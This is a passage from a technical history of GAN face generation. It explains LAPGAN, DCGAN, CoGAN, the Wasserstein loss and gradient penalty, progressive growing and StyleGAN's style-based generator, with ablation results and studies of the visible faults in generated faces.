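3. A second generator takes the blurry image and fresh random numbers, and outputs a *difference image*, containing the edges and texture that the blurry version lacks. The software adds the two together.
4. Two more generators repeat this at 32×32 and 64×64.

In symbols, $I_k = u(I_{k+1}) + h_k$, where $u$ enlarges the coarser image and $h_k$ is the difference image. Shrinking a real training photograph by half and enlarging it again produces a blurry copy, and subtracting that copy from the original gives a real difference image. Each discriminator receives the blurry copy with either the real difference image or a generated one, and estimates which it has received.

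In LAPGAN, only the 8×8 stage used dense networks, and the rest were convolutional. No discriminator judged a complete image produced by the whole chain. Denton and colleagues say they gave up on any global notion of fidelity and tried to make each step plausible. The drawback was that each generator after the first received blurred real photographs during training, but received the previous generator's output, including its mistakes, when the system ran. Radford and colleagues complained that objects in LAPGAN images looked wobbly because chaining several models introduced noise.

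Denton and colleagues also ran a formal test with human viewers, which was unusual at the time. Fifteen volunteers saw each image for between 50 milliseconds and two seconds, followed by a grey mask, and clicked to say whether it was real or generated. Across about 10,000 judgements, they accepted as real around 40 percent of the images from the best version of LAPGAN, at most 10 percent from a standard GAN, and over 90 percent of real photographs.

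This is much better evidence than a Parzen score, but the images were of CIFAR-10 objects, not faces, and were so small that even real photographs look blurry. The 40 percent figure is also for a version that was given the label of the object it had to generate. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, labels nearly always improve samples dramatically, and it is unfair to compare a model that has them with one that does not. Even without labels, LAPGAN clearly beat the standard GAN, so the pyramid helped, but some of the jump from 10 to 40 percent came from the labels.

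### DCGAN

Later in 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala introduced DCGAN, a single convolutional GAN that produced a 64×64 image in one pass. Most later GANs built on its design. Chintala had also worked on LAPGAN, which was developed largely because earlier attempts to scale up convolutional GANs had failed.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say 5×5 pixels, across the whole image and uses the same weights at every position. So a filter that has learned to draw the edge of a cheek can draw one anywhere in the image, and making the image larger adds no weights to the filter.

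The DCGAN generator starts with a latent code of 100 random numbers. One matrix multiplication turns it into a stack of 4×4 grids, called feature maps. Four convolutional layers then each double the width and height, to 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels. The discriminator does roughly the reverse, shrinking an image until a last step converts the remaining numbers into one probability.

Radford and colleagues had trouble with the convolutional designs then common in image recognition and found their own by trying many variants. Several of their design choices fixed specific failures.

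**Strided convolutions.** Recognition networks usually shrank their feature maps by pooling, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. DCGAN's discriminator instead moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height. To increase resolution, the generator spreads its inputs apart and fills the gaps with its filters. Both networks can therefore learn how to change resolution instead of using a fixed rule. Radford and colleagues do not report a specific failure that this prevented.

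DCGAN (2015) has no dense hidden layers. Averaging each feature map down to a single number, a popular replacement for dense layers, made training more stable but slower. As a compromise, DCGAN connects the discriminator's last convolutional layer directly to its output, and the latent code directly to the generator's first feature maps.

**Batch normalisation** rescales the input to each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the current batch of images. Without it, deep generators did not begin to learn, and collapsed all their samples to a single point. Using it in every layer made the samples oscillate and training unstable, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer. According to the tutorial, normalising these two layers, which handle actual pixels, would stop the model from learning the true brightness and contrast of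 the data.

As a side effect, batch normalisation made each image depend on the others in its batch. With small batches, random shifts in the batch average could influence an image more than its own latent code did. The tutorial shows one batch of sixteen samples all tinted orange and another all tinted green.

An activation is the function that each unit applies to its input. Most of the generator uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer uses tanh, which keeps pixel values between −1 and 1. With this limit, the model learned to cover the full range of colours sooner. The discriminator uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. Radford and colleagues report that this worked well, especially at higher resolution, but don't explain why. It probably helped because the generator learns entirely from gradients that pass through the discriminator,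 and an ordinary ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative.

DCGAN used Adam, a standard algorithm for updating weights, with a learning rate of 0.0002 because the recommended 0.001 was too high. Adam follows a running average of recent gradients, and its momentum setting controls how much the older ones count. The recommended momentum of 0.9 caused oscillation, and lowering it to 0.5 helped to stop it. At 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago counts for 35 percent as much as the current one, compared with 0.1 percent at 0.5. Old gradients are useful in ordinary training, but in a GAN they may point the wrong way because the other network has changed in the meantime.

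It is hard to say how much each choice contributed, because the paper doesn't give results with one component removed at a time. The failures it reports come from the team's experience while searching for a design. DCGAN also used different face data, about 350,000 colour images gathered from the web, roughly three times as many as in the Toronto database. Some instability remained, and with longer training some filters still collapsed into a single oscillating pattern.

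The faces were clearly better than those of 2014, in colour and with recognisable hair and expressions, but the published samples may have been better than the method's typical output. *GANspection* (2019) reran DCGAN on the celebrity photographs of CelebA and produced faces with many artefacts. It concluded that the original samples had been "highly selective and cherry picked". That is possible, but the rerun does not prove it, because Radford and colleagues had trained on their own face collection, not CelebA. The same rerun produced reasonably realistic bedrooms.

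GAN faces were clearly sharper than those from the main alternative of the time, the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) compared the two on CelebA at 64×64. The autoencoder's faces were sharp in the middle, where the dataset aligns everyone's features, but blurred further out. The GAN's images were sharper and had more natural textures. Researchers first attributed this to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but GANs that minimised other divergences turned out to be just as sharp. The tutorial concludes that the reason is not entirely clear.

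### Arithmetic with faces

It was not obvious that anyone could use a GAN's latent code to control a face. Radford and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on language, where other researchers had represented words as lists of numbers and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". They did the same with faces:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \bar{z}_{\text{man, glasses}} - \bar{z}_{\text{man}} + \bar{z}_{\text{woman}}$$

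Each $\bar{z}$ is the average of three latent codes whose images fit the description. From $z_{\text{new}}$, the generator produced an image of a woman wearing glasses. Adding a little noise to the code produced eight more such images. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces, much like the ghostly mixtures seen with eigenfaces.

In the 2015 DCGAN paper, Radford, Metz and Chintala also rotated generated faces. They averaged the codes of four faces looking left, did the same for four looking right, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding portions of that difference to the codes of other faces turned those faces.

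The network had learned these regularities from the photographs alone, without labels for glasses, sex or pose. They gave only rough control, though. Someone had to pick out examples of each kind from the samples, and the results were unstable with only one example per kind. The paper shows a few successes but gives no success rate, so it establishes that such directions exist but not how reliably they work. The 1999 morphable model could already change attributes in a similar way, and could turn a head by an exact amount.

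All of this was somewhat secondary to the paper's main purpose, which was to learn useful features without labels, as its title indicates. Much of the paper is about using the discriminator to classify objects.

### Coupled GAN

Figures that show GAN faces by year usually use the Coupled GAN, or CoGAN, for 2016. The one in *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations* (2019), for example, places it between DCGAN and the megapixel faces of 2017. In *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu and Tuzel (2016) aimed to generate matching pairs of images rather than better faces. A pair might show the same person with and without glasses, and the training data contained no such pairs.

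CoGAN consists of two GANs. To generate faces with and without glasses, one GAN trains on the 13,193 CelebA photographs of people wearing glasses and the other on the 189,406 of people without them. Both generators receive the same latent code and share the weights of the first five of their seven layers. A generator's early layers determine the broad content of an image, and its late layers fill in the details. The two generators therefore tend to produce the same person, and only their last two layers can differ.

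The loss does not require a matching pair, because each discriminator checks only whether an image resembles those in its own collection. The pairing comes entirely from the shared weights. When Liu and Tuzel removed the sharing in an experiment on handwritten digits, the two generators produced unrelated images.

The team could also test the digit pairs exactly, because one generator had to draw a digit and the other its negative. They inverted the first image and counted the pixels that matched the second. CoGAN matched 96.7 percent of pixels, compared with 77.8 percent for a single GAN with an input that selected the image type. The single GAN typically drew a different digit when that input changed. Agreement rose as the generators shared more layers, but sharing layers between the discriminators made no difference.

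There was no such test for faces, and the evidence is rows of printed pairs for blond hair, smiles and glasses. Liu and Tuzel also tried editing photographs. They searched for a latent code that made one generator reproduce a given photograph, then passed that code to the other generator. This worked when the first generator could reproduce the photograph, but otherwise gave blurry results.

CoGAN generated 128×128 images, twice the width and height of DCGAN's. Like DCGAN, it used batch normalisation, strided convolutions and the same settings for Adam, but its generator doubled the image's width and height one more time. The 2016 face shows what a DCGAN-style network could do on CelebA at a larger size, although CoGAN's goal was to pair images. CoGAN did not last long as a pairing method, and Sharma (2023), in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial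 Networks*, describes it as superseded by a later system, CycleGAN.

### What was still wrong in 2016

The GAN faces of 2016 were often lopsided, with eyes of different sizes or at different heights. The systematic studies of these faults examined later and better generators, so earlier ones very likely had them too. *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations* found misplaced and mismatched eyes in faces from the leading generator of 2017. *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (2020) reports asymmetric faces and mismatched eye colours in early StyleGAN images, and visible faults in the hair, eyes and background in later ones.

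It attributes such faults to the networks' lack of any model of facial anatomy. The convolutional design probably contributes. A small filter in the later layers covers one eye but not both, so the generator has to coordinate the two eyes in its first few layers, where the whole face is a grid of 4×4 or 8×8 cells. A morphable model avoids this problem because it stores both eyes as parts of one measured head.

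Low resolution only partly explains why generated hair looked smeared. At 128×128, a pixel covers more than a millimetre of a face, about ten times the width of a hair, so no generator could have drawn individual strands. But hair in a real photograph shrunk to that size still looks like hair.

The resolution was far below that of rendered faces. A 128×128 colour image contains 49,152 numbers, four times as many as a DCGAN face. Each 1920×1080 frame of Digital Emily, finished eight years earlier, contains about 6.2 million.

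## Progressive growing and the jump to megapixel faces in 2017

In 2017 Karras and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, raised the resolution of GAN faces from 128×128 to 1024×1024, or 64 times as many pixels. They relied on a loss function introduced earlier that year that grew out of attempts to explain why GAN training was so unstable.

### A loss that measures distance

Real and generated images lie on thin sheets that hardly overlap, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then stuck at $\log 2$. Its definition shows why. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $p_A = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$:

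$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_A(x)}\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_A(x)}\right]$$

If the generator cannot produce a particular photograph, $p_g$ is zero at that photograph, so $p_A$ is half of $p_{\text{data}}$ and the logarithm is $\log 2$. The same goes for any fake that never occurs among the photographs. Both averages are therefore constant at $\log 2$, so their gradients are zero.

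The non-saturating loss keeps the gradient from vanishing but makes it noisy. Arjovsky and Bottou treated the errors of a nearly perfect discriminator as random noise and proved that the generator's updates then have infinite variance, though they conceded that this assumption is too strong.

One possible fix was to add random noise to both the photographs and the fakes, which spreads out their distributions until they overlap. But the measured similarity then depends on the amount of noise. Arjovsky and Bottou suggested the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, and *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) turned it into a training method.

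The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth-mover distance. Picture the generated distribution as a pile of earth and the real one as the shape the pile should have. The distance is the least work that turns one into the other, counting each bit of earth times how far it travels:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \gamma}\left[\|x - y\|\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan that matches real images $x$ with generated images $y$, and the infimum gives the smallest average distance between matched images over all such plans. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the real data lie along a vertical line in a plane, and the generator's outputs lie along a parallel line a distance $\theta$ to the right. The Wasserstein distance is $\theta$, so it falls steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ at any nonzero gap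 and drops to 0 only when the lines meet.

Nobody can search through all the matching plans for millions of images. A theorem from the 1950s, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives the same number in another way:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\text{slope of } D \,\le\, 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

$D$ is now a critic, which outputs any number instead of a probability. Training makes that number high for photographs and low for fakes. The critic's slope can't exceed 1, a limit called the 1-Lipschitz condition. Without it, the critic could make the difference between real and fake scores arbitrarily large by scaling up all its scores. In the example of the two lines, a best critic scores each point by how far left it is. Its average score is 0 on the real line and $-\theta$ on the generated one, for a difference of $\theta$. Its slope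 is 1 everywhere, so it pushes the generator toward the real line equally strongly at any distance.

In a Wasserstein GAN, a better critic gives the generator a more accurate gradient, whereas the usual worry in GAN training is that the discriminator will become too good. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore updated the critic five times for every generator update. They also found that the critic's loss fell as samples improved, which made it useful for monitoring training. Their experiments used 64×64 images of bedrooms, not faces.

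### The gradient penalty

The limit on the slope was hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. This does bound the slope, but they called it "a clearly terrible way" to do so. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues showed that the clipped weights clustered at the two ends of the allowed range and that the critic learned only very simple functions. In a critic with 12 layers, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping limits they tried.

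They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. The critic minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

$$\hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\,G(z), \qquad \epsilon \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

The first two terms are the Wasserstein loss. The third is a penalty on the critic's slope, measured at a blend of a photograph and a generated image mixed in a random proportion. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared difference between that slope and 1. Gulrajani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, so a slope of 1.5 adds 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 to the loss. They chose these blends because the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the straight lines that join matched real and generated images. The method is an approximation because it uses random pairs instead of matched ones.

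The penalty leaves most of image space unchecked, as *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out, and early in training the blends may be far from any real photograph. The penalty also applies to slopes below 1, which the Lipschitz condition permits, and researchers disagreed about whether it should. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends penalizing only slopes above 1 and reports steadier training that is less sensitive to $\lambda$. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests, but had not studied the question fully.

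Gulrajani and colleagues' main evidence is a test of 200 networks with randomly chosen depths, activations and normalisation, trained on 32×32 photographs of objects. They scored the results with the inception score, an automatic measure that is high when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images are of many different kinds. With the gradient penalty, 189 of the 200 networks scored above 5, compared with 42 under the standard GAN loss. The counts above 7, close to the 7.24 of their standard DCGAN, were 109 and 6. They warn that the 200 networks are not a fair sample of all useful designs.

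But when a network trained successfully under both losses, the images were about equally good, and DCGAN reached that quality faster. The new loss mainly let researchers train networks that would otherwise have failed, including one with 101 layers, which was useful for building much larger face generators.

### Growing the networks

Karras and colleagues started with tiny images and enlarged both networks during training. For faces, the schedule went like this:

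1. Shrink the training photographs to 4×4 pixels and train a small generator and a small discriminator until the discriminator has processed 800,000 of them, counting repeats.
2. Add a block of layers to each network. The generator's new block doubles the resolution to 8×8, and the discriminator's new block takes 8×8 images and halves them.
3. Blend the new blocks in gradually over the next 800,000 images.
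4. Train the enlarged networks on another 800,000 images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 16×16, 32×32 and so on up to 1024×1024.

The training schedule covers eight doublings of resolution and 13.6 million images, or about 450 passes through the 30,000 photographs of CelebA-HQ, the high-resolution set that the team prepared from CelebA.

New layers start with random weights. If they took over at once, they would feed noise into layers that already worked. During a transition, the generator therefore outputs a mixture,

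$$\text{image} = (1-\alpha)\,u(\text{old output}) + \alpha\,(\text{new output})$$

where $u$ doubles the size of the old output by repeating each pixel, and $\alpha$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. A quarter of the way through the transition to 32×32, the image is 75 percent enlarged 16×16 face and 25 percent output from the new layers. The discriminator mixes its old and new input layers in the same way. The software also blends each training photograph between its two resolutions; otherwise the discriminator could presumably spot the photographs just because they were sharper.

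LAPGAN had also generated images from coarse to fine, but with a separate GAN for each scale. Progressive growing uses one generator and one discriminator, and every layer stays trainable. The early layers can therefore adjust when later ones are added, and the discriminator always evaluates the complete face.

About 90 percent of the finished generator's 23.1 million weights belong to layers that operate at 32×32 or below. The last doubling, from 512×512 to 1024×1024, adds only about 7,000. By the time training reaches large images, which are slow to process, most of the generator's weights have already been trained on millions of images.

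Karras and colleagues explain the benefit as an implicit curriculum. A network that starts at full size has to learn the layout of a face and the texture of skin at the same time. When they tracked how similar generated images were to real ones at several scales, the fixed-size network improved at every scale at roughly the same time. With progressive growing, the coarsest scale reached its best value quickly and stayed there, and the finer scales levelled off one by one.

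### Keeping small batches stable

To fit larger images into memory, Karras and colleagues reduced their batches from 16 images, at resolutions up to 128×128, to 14, 6 and finally 3 at full resolution. Gulrajani and colleagues had used 64 in the baseline configuration. Using so few images adds noise to both the gradient and the averages that batch normalisation relies on. Karras's team removed batch normalisation and added three components of their own.

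**Minibatch standard deviation** addresses the loss of variety. It is a much simpler version of minibatch discrimination, with no parameters to learn or settings to tune. The discriminator computes the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the batch, then averages the results into one number. It adds this number to its features near its last layers, as an extra map with the same value everywhere. If the generator makes the same face throughout a batch, the number is zero, which never happens with a batch of different photographs.

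**Equalised learning rate** fixes an imbalance in how fast layers learn. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so all weights move by similar amounts per step. But the standard way of setting initial weights gives smaller values to layers with more inputs. In a layer with 512 input maps and 3×3 filters, each unit has 4,608 inputs and a typical weight is about 0.02. With 16 input maps, it is about 0.12. A step of 0.001 changes the first weight by 5 percent and the second by less than 1 percent, so the same learning rate can be too high for one layer and too low for another. Karras and colleagues drew all initial weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied them by a constant fixed for each layer whenever the network used them. This keeps each layer's signals at the right size while giving all stored weights the same range and learning speed.

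The third component, **pixelwise normalisation**, prevents the two networks from driving each other's signals ever higher. The mode collapses that the team observed involved this kind of escalation. After each 3×3 convolution in the generator, the program takes the list of feature values at each pixel, $a^1, \dots, a^N$, and divides it by its root mean square:

$$b^j = \frac{a^j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (a^k)^2 + 10^{-8}}}$$

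The values at a pixel can change relative to each other but cannot all grow together. Unlike batch normalisation, this normalisation treats each image separately, so it works the same way with a batch of 64 images or three. Karras and colleagues were surprised that such a crude constraint did no harm. It changed the results little on most datasets, but it was meant to stop the values from escalating when they started to.

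The Wasserstein loss depends only on differences between the critic's scores, so adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change the loss, and the scores can drift. To keep them near zero, the team also added a penalty of 0.001 times the average squared score on photographs.

### What each change contributed

Karras and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by adding them one at a time in training runs on 128×128 CelebA faces. They used a smaller network and stopped training early, after 10 million images, to make the differences easier to see.

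Their measure was the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD), an approximate earth-mover distance between small patches of real and generated images, where lower is better. The program takes 7×7 patches from 16,384 images at each of four scales, from coarse layout to fine detail, and projects them onto 512 random directions. Each projection turns a patch into a single number, so sorting the real and generated lists is enough to find the matching with the smallest total distance. The table gives the average over the four scales, multiplied by 1,000, for photographs of faces and, separately, of bedrooms.

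| Configuration, each row adding to the one above | CelebA faces | Bedrooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of Gulrajani and colleagues, batches of 64 | 9.28 | 11.25 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 | 7.60 |
| Batches of 16 | 46.23 | 49.52 |
| New training settings, no batch or layer normalisation | 8.07 | 6.54 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 | 6.48 |
| Equalised learning rate | 4.39 | 4.02 |
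| Pixelwise normalisation | 3.56 | 4.01 |
| Full-size network and longer training | 2.96 | 3.31 |

Progressive growing more than halved the average distance for faces. The distance fell from 12.99 to 4.62 at the finest scale, but only from 8.73 to 6.06 at the coarsest. Most of the measured gain was therefore in fine detail, even though the method starts with the layout of the face.

Smaller batches then made the result almost eleven times worse, and the images looked unnatural. Much of the remaining work on faces went into reversing this decline. The new settings, minibatch standard deviation and equalised learning rate together only brought the distance back to 4.39, slightly worse than the 4.28 that progressive growing had achieved with batches of 64. Pixelwise normalisation reduced it to 3.56, a net improvement of 17 percent over the larger-batch result. The team could have kept the larger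 batches at 128×128 and avoided most of the trouble, but those batches would not have fitted in memory at 1024×1024.

On bedroom images, the new training settings alone brought the distance below its level before the batch size was reduced. The final components nearly halved it, from 7.60 to 4.01.

The order of the rows affects how much credit each component gets. Equalised learning rate improved the score on faces by 2.65 points when batches were small, but the experiment does not show what effect it would have had if added at the second row. The last row changes both the size of the network and the length of training at once. The table also has no error bars, so small changes, such as 4.02 to 4.01 on bedrooms, mean very little.

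When Karras and colleagues replaced their simplified minibatch discrimination with the original version, the score for faces worsened from 8.07 to 9.84. They also computed MS-SSIM, an older measure of how similar generated images are to each other. MS-SSIM measures variety but not realism, so it barely changed between the first row and the last, from 0.2854 to 0.2828, although the faces had clearly improved.

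### Cost and results at full resolution

Training the 1024×1024 face generator took four days on eight Nvidia Tesla V100 GPUs. The team stopped when further training produced no visible difference.

Progressive growing saved training time because small images are quick to process. In a separate test on one older processor, a Tesla P100, a growing network processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues extrapolated that a network trained at 1024×1024 from the start would have needed about 520 hours, or 5.4 times as long, to process the same number. This comparison doesn't measure the time taken to reach equal quality. The time is saved early in training, since both networks run equally fast once the growing one reaches full size. At 128×128, where they did compare quality, total training time fell by about half.

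The finished generator had an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ, measured on 50,000 images. The dataset was new, so no earlier GAN score existed for comparison. Another researcher had already produced megapixel GAN images in 2017 from a different dataset, but Karras and colleagues describe theirs as far more varied and better looking.

The best-known faces in the paper are a selection, though an appendix shows a larger set. To check that the generator had not copied its training data, the team searched for the closest training photographs using features from an image-recognition network, comparing only the central part of the face. The closest photographs showed visibly different people. This is a better check than the pixel comparison used in 2014.

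### Whether the new methods were necessary

The Wasserstein loss made megapixel faces easier to produce but was not essential. Karras and colleagues also produced them with the least-squares GAN loss, which was less stable, tended to lose variety late in training, and needed extra noise inside the discriminator to keep it from failing.

Progressive growing wasn't indispensable either. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, trained a 1024×1024 generator on CelebA-HQ at full size from the first step, without any of the stabilising components of the previous year. They used four GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cards, batches of 24 and about 300,000 updates. Their one addition was a simpler penalty, called R1, on the discriminator's slope at real photographs:

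$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right]$$

A GAN with only two adjustable numbers illustrates why the R1 penalty helps. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator outputs a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\psi$. The slope pushes the generator toward 0 and keeps getting steeper until the generator gets there, so the generator overshoots. The slope then has to reverse, and the cycle starts again. R1 flattens the discriminator around the real data, which damps this oscillation. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 converges if it starts close enough to the solution and meets certain other conditions.

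The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues does not converge on this example because it pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that it still works well in practice, and suggest that it may circle the solution closely enough to produce good images.

Their evidence on megapixel faces is a set of random samples, which shows that training succeeded but not that the faces were as good as those from progressive growing. Still, the result weakens the idea that generating large faces required a coarse-to-fine method.

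### Visible faults

The 2017 faces had far more detailed hair and skin than earlier ones, but the parts of a face often did not fit together. *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations* shows examples with eyes of different sizes, a mouth shifted to the left of the nose, and a sharp inner eye corner that points downwards. It compares the generator to a player of fukuwarai, a Japanese game in which a blindfolded person places paper eyes, a nose and a mouth on a blank face.

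These errors were regular enough for a program to detect. Software located 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and a simple classifier received only their coordinates. Its area under the ROC curve was 94 percent, which means that, given a random fake and a random photograph, it would rate the fake as more likely to be fake 94 percent of the time. The fakes that fooled it mostly had no visible defects. However, the photographs came from the whole of CelebA, while the generator had learned from the selected and reprocessed images of CelebA-HQ, so some of the difference in geometry may come from the choice of photographs.

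Colour was another weakness. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) cites flaws in the eyes, teeth and outlines of faces, including left and right eyes of different colours, as useful clues for detecting fakes. In *Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations* (2019), Matern, Riess and Stamminger also found that fairly simple visual flaws could help expose generated faces.

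Progressive growing also caused a flaw that is visible only when the face moves. If the latent code changes gradually so that the head turns, the teeth may keep facing the camera. Eyes and teeth can also stick at one place in the image and then jump to another. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) suggests that this happens because each resolution is the final output for part of the training. The layers at that resolution learn to produce as much fine detail as possible and continue to do so after training moves to higher resolutions, which ties details to fixed positions. Nvidia's researchers later dropped progressive growing for this reason.

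## StyleGAN and StyleGAN2

Nvidia researchers Karras, Laine and Aila introduced StyleGAN in December 2018 in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They kept the 2017 discriminator but redesigned the generator to feed the latent code into every layer. In the 2017 generator, the code entered at the first layer, and each later layer received only the previous layer's output. StyleGAN2 followed a year after StyleGAN, fixing several visible flaws and dropping progressive growing.

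### From a latent code to a face

StyleGAN makes a face as follows:

1. Draw a latent code $z$ of 512 random numbers.
2. Pass $z$ through the *mapping network*, eight fully connected layers that output another list of 512 numbers, $w$.
3. For each of the 18 layers of the *synthesis network*, which draws the image, multiply $w$ by a learned matrix and add learned constants. The result is that layer's *style*. It contains two numbers, a scale and a bias, for each feature map in the layer. A layer with 512 feature maps therefore has a style of 1,024 numbers.
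4. Start the image from a learned block of 512 feature maps, each 4×4 pixels. These 8,192 numbers are the same for every face.
5. In each layer, run a convolution, add random noise, and apply the style. Two layers work at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024.
6. Convert the last feature maps into red, green and blue.

Because the starting block never changes, two faces differ only through their styles and noise. Karras and colleagues first kept the old input alongside the styles, then dropped it when they noticed that the network no longer benefited from it. They call it remarkable that the synthesis network produces anything meaningful when it receives the latent code only as scales and biases.

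The whole generator has 26.2 million weights, compared with 23.1 million in the 2017 design. Deep mapping networks tended to make training unstable, so the team set the mapping network's learning rate 100 times lower than that of the rest of the generator.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

The operation that applies a style is adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

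Here $x_i$ is one feature map, $\mu(x_i)$ and $\sigma(x_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of its pixels, and $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$ are the scale and bias from the style.

A feature map with the four values 2, 2, 6 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so normalisation turns it into −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the style then applies a scale of 3 and a bias of 10, the result is 7, 7, 13 and 13. The pattern is preserved, but the style has set its strength and average level. Original values of 20, 20, 60 and 60 would have given the same result.

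AdaIN's normalization keeps each style's effect local, so each style directly controls only one convolution. The style changes how much each feature map counts in that convolution, and then the next AdaIN removes the style's scales and biases and applies new ones.

AdaIN comes from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of, say, a particular painting. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, took the scale and bias from the painting's feature maps. They argued that these two statistics carry much of an image's style. When they trained style-transfer networks on images with the same contrast, normalising each image separately still helped a great deal, but it helped much less when the training images already had the same style. StyleGAN has no painting to copy from, so it computes the scales and biases from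 $w$.

### Noise for hair and pores

Much of the detail in a portrait is random, such as the exact position of each hair, which doesn't matter as long as the hair looks right overall. A traditional generator has to derive all such detail from the latent code, which uses up capacity and often produces repeating patterns.

StyleGAN gives each layer a fresh image of random noise. The layer multiplies the noise by a learned strength for each feature map and adds it to the output of the convolution. When Karras and colleagues kept the styles fixed and changed only the noise, individual hairs moved, but the person and the pose stayed the same. Across 100 such versions of a face, pixels varied most in the hair, the outlines and parts of the background, and somewhat in the reflections in the eyes. Without noise, the faces looked painted. Noise in the coarse layers produced large curls, while noise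 in the fine layers produced small curls and skin pores.

The loss function does not assign these roles to styles and noise. A style scales a whole feature map at once, which suits properties like pose or lighting that must be consistent across the image. Noise differs from pixel to pixel, so a generator that used it to set the pose would turn different parts of the head in different directions, and the discriminator would detect that.

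### Style mixing

Since each layer has its own style, the layers need not all use the same $w$. In style mixing, the early layers use the $w$ of one face and the later layers use the $w$ of another. Karras and colleagues copied the styles of a face B into a face A, one range of layers at a time:

| Styles copied from B | Resolutions | What A takes from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse | 4×4 to 8×8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses |
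| Middle | 16×16 to 32×32 | Smaller facial features, hair style, open or closed eyes |
| Fine | 64×64 to 1024×1024 | Mainly colours and fine texture |

The geometry of convolutions largely explains why styles at low resolutions control large features and styles at high resolutions control small ones. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates how much of a 256×256 image a single value inside StyleGAN2 can affect. Each later filter extends the value's reach by one pixel on every side, and each doubling of resolution doubles that reach. A value at the 8×8 stage can affect a patch 251 pixels wide, nearly the whole picture. At 32×32 the patch is 59 pixels wide, and at 128×128 it is only 11. A high-resolution style still acts everywhere in the image, because it scales the whole feature map, but it can change only small patterns and colours.

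*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) measured how much information each of 16 StyleGAN layers held about shape, colour, lighting, gloss and artistic style, using images for which these properties were known. It found that the properties were clearly separated across the layers, in a hierarchy. The images were not of faces, so this separation does not depend on anything specific to faces.

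Mixing works well only if the generator has practised it. During training, Karras and colleagues therefore made 90 percent of the images from two latent codes, switching at a random layer. They call this mixing regularisation. They also trained generators with other shares of mixed images and measured the FID of each with one to four codes per image, on FFHQ, the set of Flickr portraits released with StyleGAN:

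| Codes per image in the test | No mixing in training | Half mixed | 90% mixed | All mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.40 | 4.83 |
| Two | 8.22 | 6.10 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Three | 12.88 | 8.71 | 6.88 | 6.63 |
| Four | 17.41 | 11.61 | 9.03 | 8.40 |

Mixing regularisation made almost no difference to ordinary faces, which use one code. Its benefit was control.

### Why a second latent space helps

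The purpose of the mapping network is less obvious, because it turns one list of 512 numbers into another, and the synthesis network could have used the first list directly.

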